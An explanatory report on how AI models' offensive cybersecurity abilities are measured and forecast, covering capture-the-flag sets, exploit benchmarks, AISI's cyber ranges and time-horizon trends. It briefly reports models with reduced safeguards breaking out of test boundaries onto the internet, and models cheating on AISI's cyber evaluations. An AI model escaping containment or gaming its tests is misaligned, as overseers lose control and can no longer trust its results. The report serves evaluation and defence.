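# When AI Systems Do Better on Cybersecurity Tests Than Their Developers Forecast

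## What counts as a capability surprise in cybersecurity

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, spent five months building a cyber range, a simulated company network for such models to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

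A capability surprise is a test result clearly above what someone had expected before the test began. News coverage tends to focus on the result rather than the expectation. Some reports of the AISI test compared the five months it took to build with the fastest run, which took about five hours. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares making a test with passing it. The result was a surprise because AISI had expected the network to last, and how strong it is as evidence depends on how firmly, and in what form, AISI had committed to that expectation.

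### Vulnerabilities, exploits and agents

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, or in how it is set up, that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow, such as logging in without a password. An exploit is the code or sequence of inputs that takes advantage of the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so the maker has had zero days to fix it. Once the maker knows, it can publish a patch (a corrected version), which everyone who runs the software then has to install.

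Breaking into a company usually takes more than one exploit. An intruder who controls one machine looks around, collects passwords, moves to a better-placed machine and continues until the target is within reach. Language models were of little use for this for a long time because a model by itself only takes in and returns text. Programmers turn a model into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's output to tools such as a command line, feeds the results back and lets the model choose the next step. The loop runs until the model reaches the goal or uses up its token budget, the most text it may read and write in one attempt. An agent works autonomously when no person intervenes between the instruction and the end of the run.

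The scaffold can greatly affect how well a model performs. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared agents on SWE-bench, a public set of software-engineering tasks. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with only a basic scaffold. Anyone who forecasts a model's performance therefore has to state which scaffold it will have.

Skill of this kind is dual-use, meaning it can help both defenders and attackers. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as an example. According to Anthropic, the model can identify zero-days and turn them into working exploits. A software maker can use that ability to find and patch flaws in its own products, while a criminal can use it to break in through the same flaws. Defenders can also use such skill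 in other ways, which AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* groups under hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response.

Much then depends on whether attackers or defenders act faster. A patch protects only the machines whose owners have installed it, and an attacker can study the patch to learn where the flaw was. A test score measures the skill both sides would use, but it doesn't show which side will use it sooner.

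### Who measures, and who acts on the results

Developers test their own models during training and before release. They can start earlier than anyone else and know the model best, but they have a product to sell. AISI, which the UK government set up in 2023, had studied more than 30 leading systems by the time of its trends report. It often gets access to models before launch. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025.

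The British and American institutes share work. In 2024 they jointly examined a version of OpenAI's o1 before its release. More recently, NIST published results for the Chinese model Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated network that AISI designed. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

Developers also hire private security companies, such as Irregular, to test their models. Outside testers often receive a version with some safeguards removed, because they would learn little about a model's ability to attack if it refused to try. Removing safeguards carries a risk. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models, running with reduced safeguards, went beyond the intended boundaries of outside tests and reached the public internet.

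In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as a verdict on whether the model was safe or fit for release. That decision lay with OpenAI, not the testers. Developers now mostly tie release decisions to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards.

Security agencies also act on test results by issuing advice and warnings. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that after the AISI test of the Astra models, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. According to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, the intelligence agencies of the United States, Canada, the UK, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that models with advanced hacking skills were months away from public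 availability.

Not all the government agencies that have to act have access to the model. While Anthropic was holding back Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's testing institute could use it. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* noted that CISA, which protects civilian government networks in the US, did not have access.

### Three grades of evidence

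All these people plan around some idea of what the next models will be able to do. When a result overtakes the idea, officials and journalists tend to call progress "faster than expected", and the phrase covers cases of very unequal strength. From strongest to weakest, the evidence for a capability surprise comes in three grades:

1. **Missed forecast.** Before the result, somebody recorded a prediction of the same quantity under the same test conditions, and the result fell beyond the range they had stated.
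2. **Exceeded trend.** Somebody published a rate of past progress, and a new result lies above the continuation of that line, though the authors had not offered the line as a prediction.
3. **Reported surprise.** After the result, people say that they had expected less, and no earlier record shows what they had expected.

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory writes on 1 March that it is 90% sure its next model will solve between 40 and 55 of a fixed set of 100 security puzzles. The forecast specifies one attempt at each puzzle, a token budget and a named scaffold. In June the model solves 78 under those conditions. This counts as a missed forecast because anybody can check the March document and see that the result is 23 puzzles above the top of the range.

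A score of 57 would be much weaker evidence. On 100 puzzles that a model solves about half the time, luck alone typically moves the total by about five either way, and even a well-calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges should miss one result in ten. Test conditions matter too. If the laboratory had raised the token budget tenfold between March and June, part of the model's 78 might be due to the larger budget, and nobody could say how much of the forecast error came from misjudging the model.

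In a hypothetical case of an exceeded trend, an institute publishes a chart showing that the best score on a test rose by five points every quarter for two years. The chart's trend line stops at the present. The next model raises the best score by fifteen points in one quarter. This surprises readers who had extended the line themselves, but the institute had not predicted any future scores.

In its trends report, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling roughly every eight months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI also wrote that the report "should not be read as a forecast" and called eight months an upper bound on the doubling time, so faster growth would not have contradicted the estimate.

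In February 2026 AISI shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above even that trend line, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated break or a new, faster trend. This is good evidence that the models scored higher than past growth would suggest, but poor evidence that anyone at AISI forecast badly, because a fitted line summarises the past and the people who fitted it may have had reasons to expect the trend to change.

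An example of reported surprise is a developer's head of security writing on launch day that nobody on the team had expected the new model to get past the third stage of a ten-stage test, and that it finished all ten. No memo, poll or bet from before the launch records that expectation. The statement may be sincere, but people's memories of what they expected are unreliable. People who know an outcome tend to recall having seen it coming, which hides real surprises, while a team with a result to publicise gains from calling it astonishing. A colleague who did expect the model to finish all ten stages also has little reason to post about it.

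De Zoete's remark about the AISI network stays in this lowest grade unless a dated prediction supports it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* states that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the network, but gives neither a date nor a document. Thesis9 reports that AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year, and the figures and dates of those forecasts would also help. The remark is still better supported than most of its kind, since an institute is unlikely to spend five months on a test that it expects a model to solve the first time it is used.

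Even if AISI had dated its prediction, the test conditions would make it hard to compare with the result. Help Net Security explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services directly from their starting machine, so the network they beat was somewhat easier than the one AISI had in mind.

Whether a result is a surprise also depends on whose expectations it is compared with. The day before AISI published, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that leading models were advancing much faster than anyone had expected, The Jakarta Post reports. "Anyone" is too strong for AI progress in general. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, argues in *The AI security landscape* that recent gains are in line with long-term trends and are not a sudden jump. It cites a forecast recorded in early 2025, when a group of researchers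 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering test, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models came close to that.

The example shows that careful people could predict part of this. It does not carry over to hacking, because the researchers forecast models' performance at software engineering, and skill at breaking into networks may not grow at the same pace. AISI counted Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps it had seen on its own cyber tests since testing began. For cybersecurity, the Forum would need a forecast of a cyber score that proved equally accurate.

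### What a wrong forecast costs

Safeguards take months to build. A developer has to train the model to refuse certain requests, build filters and monitoring, and decide which users to trust with more access. Defenders at other organizations have to replace old systems and rehearse their response to an intrusion. They all have to start before the test results come in, based on a forecast, so if capabilities arrive sooner than forecast, there will be a period without protection.

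Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build, and its builders expect the dangerous capability in month nine, so they start in month three. If the capability arrives in month five, they still finish in month nine, leaving four months without the safeguard. If they had expected the capability in month eighteen, they would not have started by month five. They would start then and finish in month eleven, leaving six months without the safeguard.

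If somebody notices the new capability as soon as it exists, the gap is generally the shorter of the forecast error and the building time. If the builders have not yet started, each month before anyone runs the test can add a month to the gap.

How a planner can prepare for the next surprise depends on the grade of the evidence. A missed forecast gives the size of the error and the method that led to it, so the planner can correct the method or start earlier by a known margin. An exceeded trend gives a revised growth rate. If a planner is waiting for the time horizon to grow fourfold, or two doublings, the wait is 16 months at eight months per doubling and a little over nine months at 4.7. The difference of more than six months is longer than the whole building project in the example. A reported surprise gives neither the size of an error nor a revised rate, so it supports little more than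 general advice to hurry.

A developer can avoid the gap only by holding the model back until its safeguards are ready. The wrong forecast then delays the release but exposes nobody to risk from that model. Other developers don't have to wait, and some release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's filters or monitoring.

AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model when AISI tested it in 2026, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. Earlier open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes that the seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, and that AISI treats it as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer scenarios. Peter Haigh, the UK NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models with skills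 comparable to the Astra models' during 2027. If a company starts a six-month overhaul of its network when a closed model surprises its testers, an open-weight model of similar skill may come out before the overhaul is finished.

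## How cybersecurity tests produce a score

Missed forecasts, exceeded trends and the lag between open-weight and closed models are all measured by comparing test scores. The people who build and run a test make many choices that affect the score. For example, the same model can score 30% or 97% depending on how they count repeated attempts.

### One attempt from start to finish

Many cybersecurity tests consist of capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs). A CTF is a self-contained security puzzle, solved by finding the flag, a secret text string hidden inside it. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 of these puzzles, taken from competitions for human hackers, and was published with the agent used to attempt them.

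One puzzle is a website that asks visitors for a password and a one-time code. One of the site's files contains a working username and password, and a programming error lets visitors in without a valid one-time code. To reach the flag, a model has to find both flaws and write an exploit that combines them.

The attempt begins with a prompt that gives the model its goal, the website's address and a list of the site's files. The model works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. The container runs Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools. The website runs in a second container, which the model can reach only over the network. The model can read a copy of the site's files, but that copy contains a dummy flag. The real flag is only on the server, so the model needs a working exploit to get it.

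The scaffold then starts its loop. On each turn the model receives only the prompt and the last three exchanges, so it replies with a command and notes on its progress. Anything older is lost unless the model has repeated it in those notes. Zhang and colleagues ended the run after 15 turns if the model had not submitted an answer. Other testers cap the tokens, time or money, which AISI says keeps tests affordable and comparable.

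Finally, a program compares the model's answer with the real flag and records a 1 if they match or a 0 if they don't. Nobody has to judge the quality of the attempt, so the check takes little effort and is hard to dispute. The score can still overstate or understate the model's skill. A model may get the flag by a route that the puzzle's designers never intended, and AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A fault in the test software may also stop a capable model from getting the flag. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* lists this risk among the limitations of pass rates. Testers can look for both problems by reading the transcript, the full record of the model's actions and the responses it received.

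### From attempts to a percentage

Testers usually run each task more than once, because a model that fails on one attempt may succeed on another with the same prompt. They commonly turn these pass-or-fail results into a percentage in one of two ways. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that the model solves in a single attempt, on average, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k separate attempts.

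If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each run, and the runs are independent, its pass@k (the chance of at least one success in k runs) is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 30% chance per run, the model's pass@1 is 30%. Ten runs all fail with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%, so its pass@10 is about 97%.

Nobody can convert pass@1 for a whole set of tasks into pass@10, or the reverse, without knowing how the successes are spread across the tasks. Suppose one model always solves the same 50 tasks out of 100 and never the others. Its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 50%. A second model has a 50% chance of solving each task on each attempt, so its pass@1 is also 50%, but its pass@10 is 99.9%. A pass@1 forecast of 50% would be correct for both models, but if the laboratory published only pass@10, the forecast would look correct for the first model and far too low for the second.

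Pass@k is the more useful figure when an attacker can retry freely and can tell when an attempt has worked, because the attacker then needs only one success. If the first failed attempt would alert a defender, pass@1 is more useful.

### Capture-the-flag sets

Cybench rates the difficulty of its tasks by first solve time, the time the fastest human team needed in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Measured times are better than a designer's guess, but these reflect only the fastest team's performance. The competition that supplied 17 of the 40 tasks had 4,493 teams, according to the launch post by Zhang and colleagues, and most of them would have been much slower than the fastest.

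Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at the benchmark's launch in 2024. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 7 of the 40 flags (17.5%) with one attempt at each. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

Since most tasks were too hard, Zhang and colleagues also split them into subtasks, a series of questions that leads to the flag. For the website puzzle, the first question is which file contains the account credentials. This gave two more scores: whether the model finds the flag after working through the questions, and what share of the questions it answers correctly.

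| Scoring rule, one attempt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag found without guidance | 17.5% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| Flag found after guiding questions | 15.0% | 17.5% | 10.0% |
| Share of guiding questions answered correctly | 43.9% | 28.7% | 46.8% |

Each of the three models ranks first under one of the rules. The rules can also give different results for a single run. On the website puzzle, GPT-4o found the flag even though it had wrongly answered the question about where the faulty code check was. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* page lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.257, a score that draws on both guided and unguided runs and includes partial credit. If that were the share of flags found, the model would have solved about ten puzzles, but it solved seven.

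Extra attempts and other scaffolds changed the launch scores less. When Zhang and colleagues counted the best of three attempts, GPT-4o's score rose from 12.5% to 17.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did not change. Claude reached 20%, the highest unguided score at launch, when its scaffold included either a fuller terminal or web search. The same additions lowered GPT-4o's score.

Zhang and colleagues meant Cybench to stay relevant for years and planned to add tasks. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, says that his company had judged public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025, little more than a year after Cybench came out. A test is saturated when the best models pass so often that it can no longer be used to rank them or measure their ability.

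Slater's account is weaker evidence than the launch results. Armadin sells automated attack testing, and its agents beat the public benchmarks with the help of additional training and human expertise, so their results are not those of models as developers release them. Slater's statement supports the view that Cybench quickly stopped being useful for measuring progress. But he gives no percentage or scoring rule for it, so we can't measure the growth from 17.5% with one attempt in 2024 to "saturated" in 2025.

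Scores on any public test may also rise partly because models remember the tasks from training. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* warns that models take in published challenges during training, which distorts their scores, so the company keeps a set of private tasks. When Zhang and colleagues launched their test, they found that nearly all the solved tasks had come out after the models' training data ended, though they could not settle the question for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Later models could have trained on any of the test's 40 puzzles, which all date from March 2024 or earlier.

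AISI's own suite had 96 tasks by July 2026, covering reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), cryptography, attacks on websites and the discovery and exploitation of flaws. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need. For comparisons with older models it uses 70 of them, which AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* divides as follows:

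- 18 tasks for technical non-experts, such as data analysts
- 25 for apprentices, with roughly one to three years in cybersecurity
- 19 for practitioners, with three to ten years
- 8 for experts, with ten years or more

These labels are less exact than first solve times, and their definitions have changed. In its trends report, AISI described apprentice level as less than one year of experience, so "apprentice-level" may mean different things in different AISI documents.

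In the July comparison, AISI gave each model five attempts at each task and reported the average success rate, which estimates pass@1. The set has only eight expert tasks, so each accounts for up to 12.5 percentage points of the expert-level score. The suite is also becoming too easy for the strongest models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

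A CTF mostly tests one skill at a time, in a small program with a deliberately planted flaw. A model that does well has shown that it can solve such puzzles when it knows there is something to find.

### Tests on real software

Other tests use accidental flaws in software that people actually run. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* arranges the possible outcomes in levels. A model may trigger a known flaw, exploit it to run its own code on the target, and then use that access for an attacker's purpose, such as stealing data. A score depends heavily on which of these counts as success.

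CyberGym tests only whether a model can trigger known vulnerabilities. It contains 1,507 of them from 188 software projects, and a model succeeds if it produces an input that crashes the program through the flaw. In June 2026, LLM Stats, a site that collects scores, listed Mythos Preview at 83.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81.8%.

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, object that a crash is only an early stage of an exploit. They took 41 known bugs in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, and divided the path from bug to full control into 16 capabilities in five tiers. A model first reaches the faulty code, then triggers the bug, then gains limited control of memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain such damage. In the last two tiers, it gets past the sandbox to the rest of the program's memory and then runs any code it chooses.

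Programs check each capability. To test whether an exploit can read memory it should not reach, the grader hides a random number there that the exploit must return. The number changes each time, so a guess or a false claim earns no credit. The two models had nearly equal scores on CyberGym but are far apart on this scale. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 of the 16 capabilities without help and GPT-5.5 averaged 4.30. Mythos Preview also has the best result so far, averaging 9.90 with occasional hints and reaching the top tier on 21 of the 41 bugs.

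The ExploitBench leaderboard uses two scoring rules. Anthropic explains that a model's tier is the highest it reached in three trials, while the average number of capabilities covers all trials. More trials can therefore raise a model's tier but never lower it, whereas the average can also fall. ExploitBench doesn't test whether a model can find a flaw, because it gives the model a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it.

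*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has 898 tasks built on flaws in ordinary programs, in V8 and in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In each task, the model gets an input that triggers the flaw and has one two-hour attempt to turn it into an exploit that reads a protected flag. Because real programs contain other flaws too, a second AI agent then reads the transcript and decides whether the exploit used the assigned flaw.

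The judge greatly affects the score. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, of which 120 counted. Mythos Preview captured 226, of which 157 counted, the best score in the study. Wang and colleagues compared two judges with human reviewers on 58 runs. One agreed with the humans every time, and the other twice accepted an exploit for an unrelated flaw. Only the more lenient judge scored Mythos Preview's runs, so its 157 may include a few flags that should not have counted.

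Mythos Preview's 157 successes make up 17.5% of the 898 tasks, but the highest possible score is probably well below 898 because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Together, all the models solved 239 tasks across all the experiments, including some six-hour runs. Wang and colleagues obtained the main scores with the software's standard defences switched off and the developers' safety filters removed. When they switched the defences on and repeated the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157. With OpenAI's default filters back in place, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit, so its score of 120 reflects what the model can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from it.

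Lee and Brumley criticise the two-hour limit because a model on a slow service gets fewer turns in that time than a model on a fast one. They limit runs to 300 turns instead, and point out that the number of turns in ExploitGym varied about eightfold between models. Much of that spread arose because models ran for different lengths of time. Claude Opus 4.7, which took the fewest turns, ended its runs after 14 minutes on average, often because it had concluded that the flaw could not be exploited. The number of turns per minute varied by a factor of about two and a half between models, which is still enough to affect a ranking. However, a turn limit has its own bias, because a one-line command and a long stretch of reasoning each count as one turn.

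Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that they mostly measure how well a model can construct exploits. In Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the model usually has to find a way in as well. The targets are real phones, databases, hosted services and networks with most of their normal defences. Irregular plants no flaws and gives the model no hint where to look, only an objective that Irregular can verify, such as altering a text message on a phone from an app that lacks permission to do so.

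Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a best score of 86 out of 226 challenges. Irregular groups the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions are rough. Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and 30% of the "Medium" ones. Some challenges also have incomplete defences. For one browser challenge, Irregular had disabled the content sandbox, so the exploit Astra found would not have taken over an ordinary browser by itself.

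FrontierCyber scores will also be hard to compare over time. When a model finds a flaw, Irregular reports it to the software's maintainers. Once they fix it, the next model is tested on slightly different software. Irregular avoided this problem for Astra by comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same snapshot of the benchmark. A forecast of a later score would also have to specify the snapshot.

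### Cyber ranges

Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out an attack with many linked steps, not just a single exploit. AISI's first range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnets (separate segments of the network). The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

The model starts with access to the network and a set of hacking tools. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the range's goal as stealing data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the model has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and figure out how unfamiliar programs work. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run. A run that long soon exceeds what a model can read at once, so the scaffold condenses the earlier text as the run continues.

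AISI reports both how many runs finish the attack and how many steps the model completes on average. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. When no model has finished a range, the average can still show which models got further.

The number of finished runs can also jump after a small improvement. If a model has a 96% chance of getting past each of 32 steps, its chance of completing all of them is 0.96^32, or about 27%. At 98% per step, the chance is about 52%, so a forecaster who looked only at finished runs would see the success rate nearly double after a gain of two percentage points per step. These are not estimates for any actual model, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry some of them.

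Help Net Security describes AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so AISI drew no conclusion about its skill with industrial equipment. A chain of steps can therefore hide what a model is able to do. When a model stalls, the step count alone doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of its plan.

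A newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on "The Last Ones" in AISI's July comparison, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

Neither range tests whether the model can get into the network. They also have no defenders who respond to the attack and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded from the first Mythos Preview result that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but that the test could not show how the model would do against a well-defended one.

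### How little ten runs settle

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model finishes a range in 3 of 10 runs, the natural estimate is 30%, but the usual 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of about 7% would succeed three or more times in only about one in 40 sets of ten runs, and a model with a true rate of about 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely.

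This uncertainty also affects pass@k. The 97% figure is based on a true success rate of exactly 30%. If the true rate is 7%, the chance of at least one success in ten further runs is only about 50%, while at a true rate of 65%, at least one success is practically certain.

| Successes in 10 runs | True success rates that fit (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% |
| 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 | 7% to 65% |
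| 6 | 26% to 88% |

Mythos Preview's successes rose from 3 to 6 between its two versions, but the intervals overlap widely. If the versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty runs, luck would produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time. The newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", which the older one had not, and this is better evidence of real progress.

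The first row of the table matters most for claims that no model can solve a range. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten runs in a row about 35% of the time. Testers could then call the range unsolved and, if a slightly better model solved it a month later, report a large improvement that was partly due to chance.

More runs would help and need not be expensive. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A hundred runs would cost about $8,500, and 30 successes would narrow the interval to between about 21% and 40%. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

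Running a model more times on one network does not show how it would do on a different one, so testers also need more tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.5% on Cybench, which has 40 puzzles. If those are a fair sample of similar puzzles, its true rate could be from about 7% to 33%. Mythos Preview also scored 17.5% on ExploitGym, but across 898 tasks, and the same calculation gives about 15% to 20%. AISI had two test networks when it published the Mythos Preview results, so even a thousand runs on each would have measured the model's skill on only those two networks.

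## How test scores are turned into a trend

Pass rates are a poor measure of progress over several years because they stop at 100%, and because a gain of ten percentage points on easy puzzles may represent less progress than the same gain on hard ones. Researchers therefore convert pass rates into time horizons, which have no fixed ceiling. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the method for software engineering, and AISI and others have since applied it to hacking.

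### From pass rates to a time horizon

The testers first assign each task a human time t, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. They run the model on all the tasks, record how often it succeeds, and fit a curve that describes how success declines as tasks get longer:

P(success) = logistic(a − b·log2 t)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number x into a probability. It equals 50% when x is 0 and 80% when x is about 1.39. Because the formula uses the logarithm of t, every doubling of task length lowers x by the same amount, b, whether the task grows from 10 to 20 minutes or from 4 to 8 hours. The testers choose the values of a and b that best fit the model's successes and failures.

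The 80% horizon is the task length t at which a − b·log2 t equals 1.39, so log2 t = (a − 1.39)/b. For a hypothetical model with a = 6, b = 1 and t in minutes, log2 t is 4.61, so the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes. The 50% horizon is 2^6, or 64 minutes. The model's predicted chance of success on an eight-hour task is 5%.

The gap between the two horizons widens when the success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. If b were 0.6 and the 50% horizon were still 64 minutes, the 80% horizon would be only 13 minutes. In *BRIDGE* (2026), a study that infers human completion times from models' results, the best models of 2025 had 50% horizons of roughly one to two and a half hours, but at 80% even the most recent ones were largely limited to tasks of less than an hour.

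The curve comes from exam design. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), the software engineer Sean Peters explains that exam designers use such curves to place each student's ability and each question's difficulty on a single scale. METR's contribution was to measure difficulty by how long a task takes a human.

AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to AISI, this means that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite. The 16 minutes is not how long the model works, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) likewise warns against reading METR's horizons as the time an agent can work unattended. Human time is only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model. AISI notes that models fail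 at some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard.

### From time horizons to a doubling time

To get a trend, researchers take each model that was the best of its time and plot its horizon against its release date. If horizons grow exponentially, their logarithms lie on a straight line:

log2 H = c + m/D

Here H is the horizon, m is the number of months since the starting date, and c sets the height of the line at that date. D is the doubling time, the number of months the horizon takes to double.

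In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. According to AISI's trends report, the 50% horizon rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. AISI's February 2026 estimate, 4.7 months at 80% success, covered only the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. These models are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering.

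The two estimates therefore differ in their starting dates as well as in their newest models. Some of the drop from 8 to 4.7 months may come from leaving out the slower years before late 2024. METR's doubling time for software tasks is also shorter when earlier years are left out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites 196 days for 2019 to 2025 (95% interval 162 to 223) and 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). A shorter period reflects the current pace better if growth has really sped up, but it contains fewer models, so chance affects the result more.

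AISI kept its February estimate internal until May, when it published the estimate with results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Both models had far exceeded the 8-month and 4.7-month trends. When Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview in early April, outsiders had only the 8-month figure.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, a little over six months before Mythos Preview. Starting from the first release, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 28 minutes by early April 2026 if it doubled every eight months, and to about 40 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. These figures illustrate the difference between the two rates and are not AISI's predictions for April, since a single model can lie above or below the fitted line.

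AISI checked how much its estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn. The doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold if it doubles every 4.1 months, 5.3-fold if it doubles every 5.0 months, and 2.8-fold if it doubles every eight months. The check does not cover errors in the tasks or in their human times, so the full uncertainty is wider than the 4.1 to 5.0 month range.

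AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Errors in these times affect the doubling time if they are proportionally larger for some task lengths than for others. If every time were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. But if the one-hour times were right and the eight-hour tasks really took four hours, an apparent rise in horizon from one hour to eight would be two doublings instead of three. A doubling time of 4.7 months would then really be about seven. AISI has only a few timings for its longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

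### When a model passes the longest tasks

The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert an estimated 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt with the 2.5-million-token cap, and the sixth on every attempt without it. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with the cap. These results are strong evidence that the models' horizons are not short, but they provide almost no evidence of how long the horizons are.

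To see why, suppose a model makes one attempt at each of six 12-hour tasks and solves them all. With b = 1, its chance of doing so depends on its true 80% horizon as follows:

| True 80% horizon | Chance on one 12-hour task | Chance of solving all six |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 60% | 4% |
| 12 hours | 80% | 26% |
| 24 hours | 92% | 59% |
| 96 hours | 99% | 93% |
| 768 hours | 99.9% | 99.6% |

A model that succeeds at all six tasks is unlikely to have a six-hour horizon, because a model with that horizon would usually fail at least one. But its horizon could be 24 hours, 96 hours or anything longer. More attempts at the same six tasks could raise the lower bound, but to find an upper bound, the testers would need tasks that the model sometimes fails.

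AISI measures uncertainty by drawing 1,000 random samples of its own tasks and runs and recalculating the horizon for each. When a model has succeeded in nearly all its long runs, nearly all the long runs in each sample are successes too, so the upper end of the estimated range is very high. The steepness of the curve is also uncertain because, AISI says, its tasks are not long enough to determine how sharply the two models' reliability would fall on longer ones.

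METR faces a similar limit with software tasks. When *The Customer Is the Builder* extends METR's trend, it follows METR's rule of leaving out models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. This avoids fitting a line to values that the tasks can't measure precisely, but it also removes the models that would show most clearly whether progress has sped up.

### How the token cap changes the trend

AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens per task keeps results comparable and makes it possible to calculate horizons. In May AISI wrote that without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate them. It acknowledged that the cap and the simple scaffold it used understated what the models could do.

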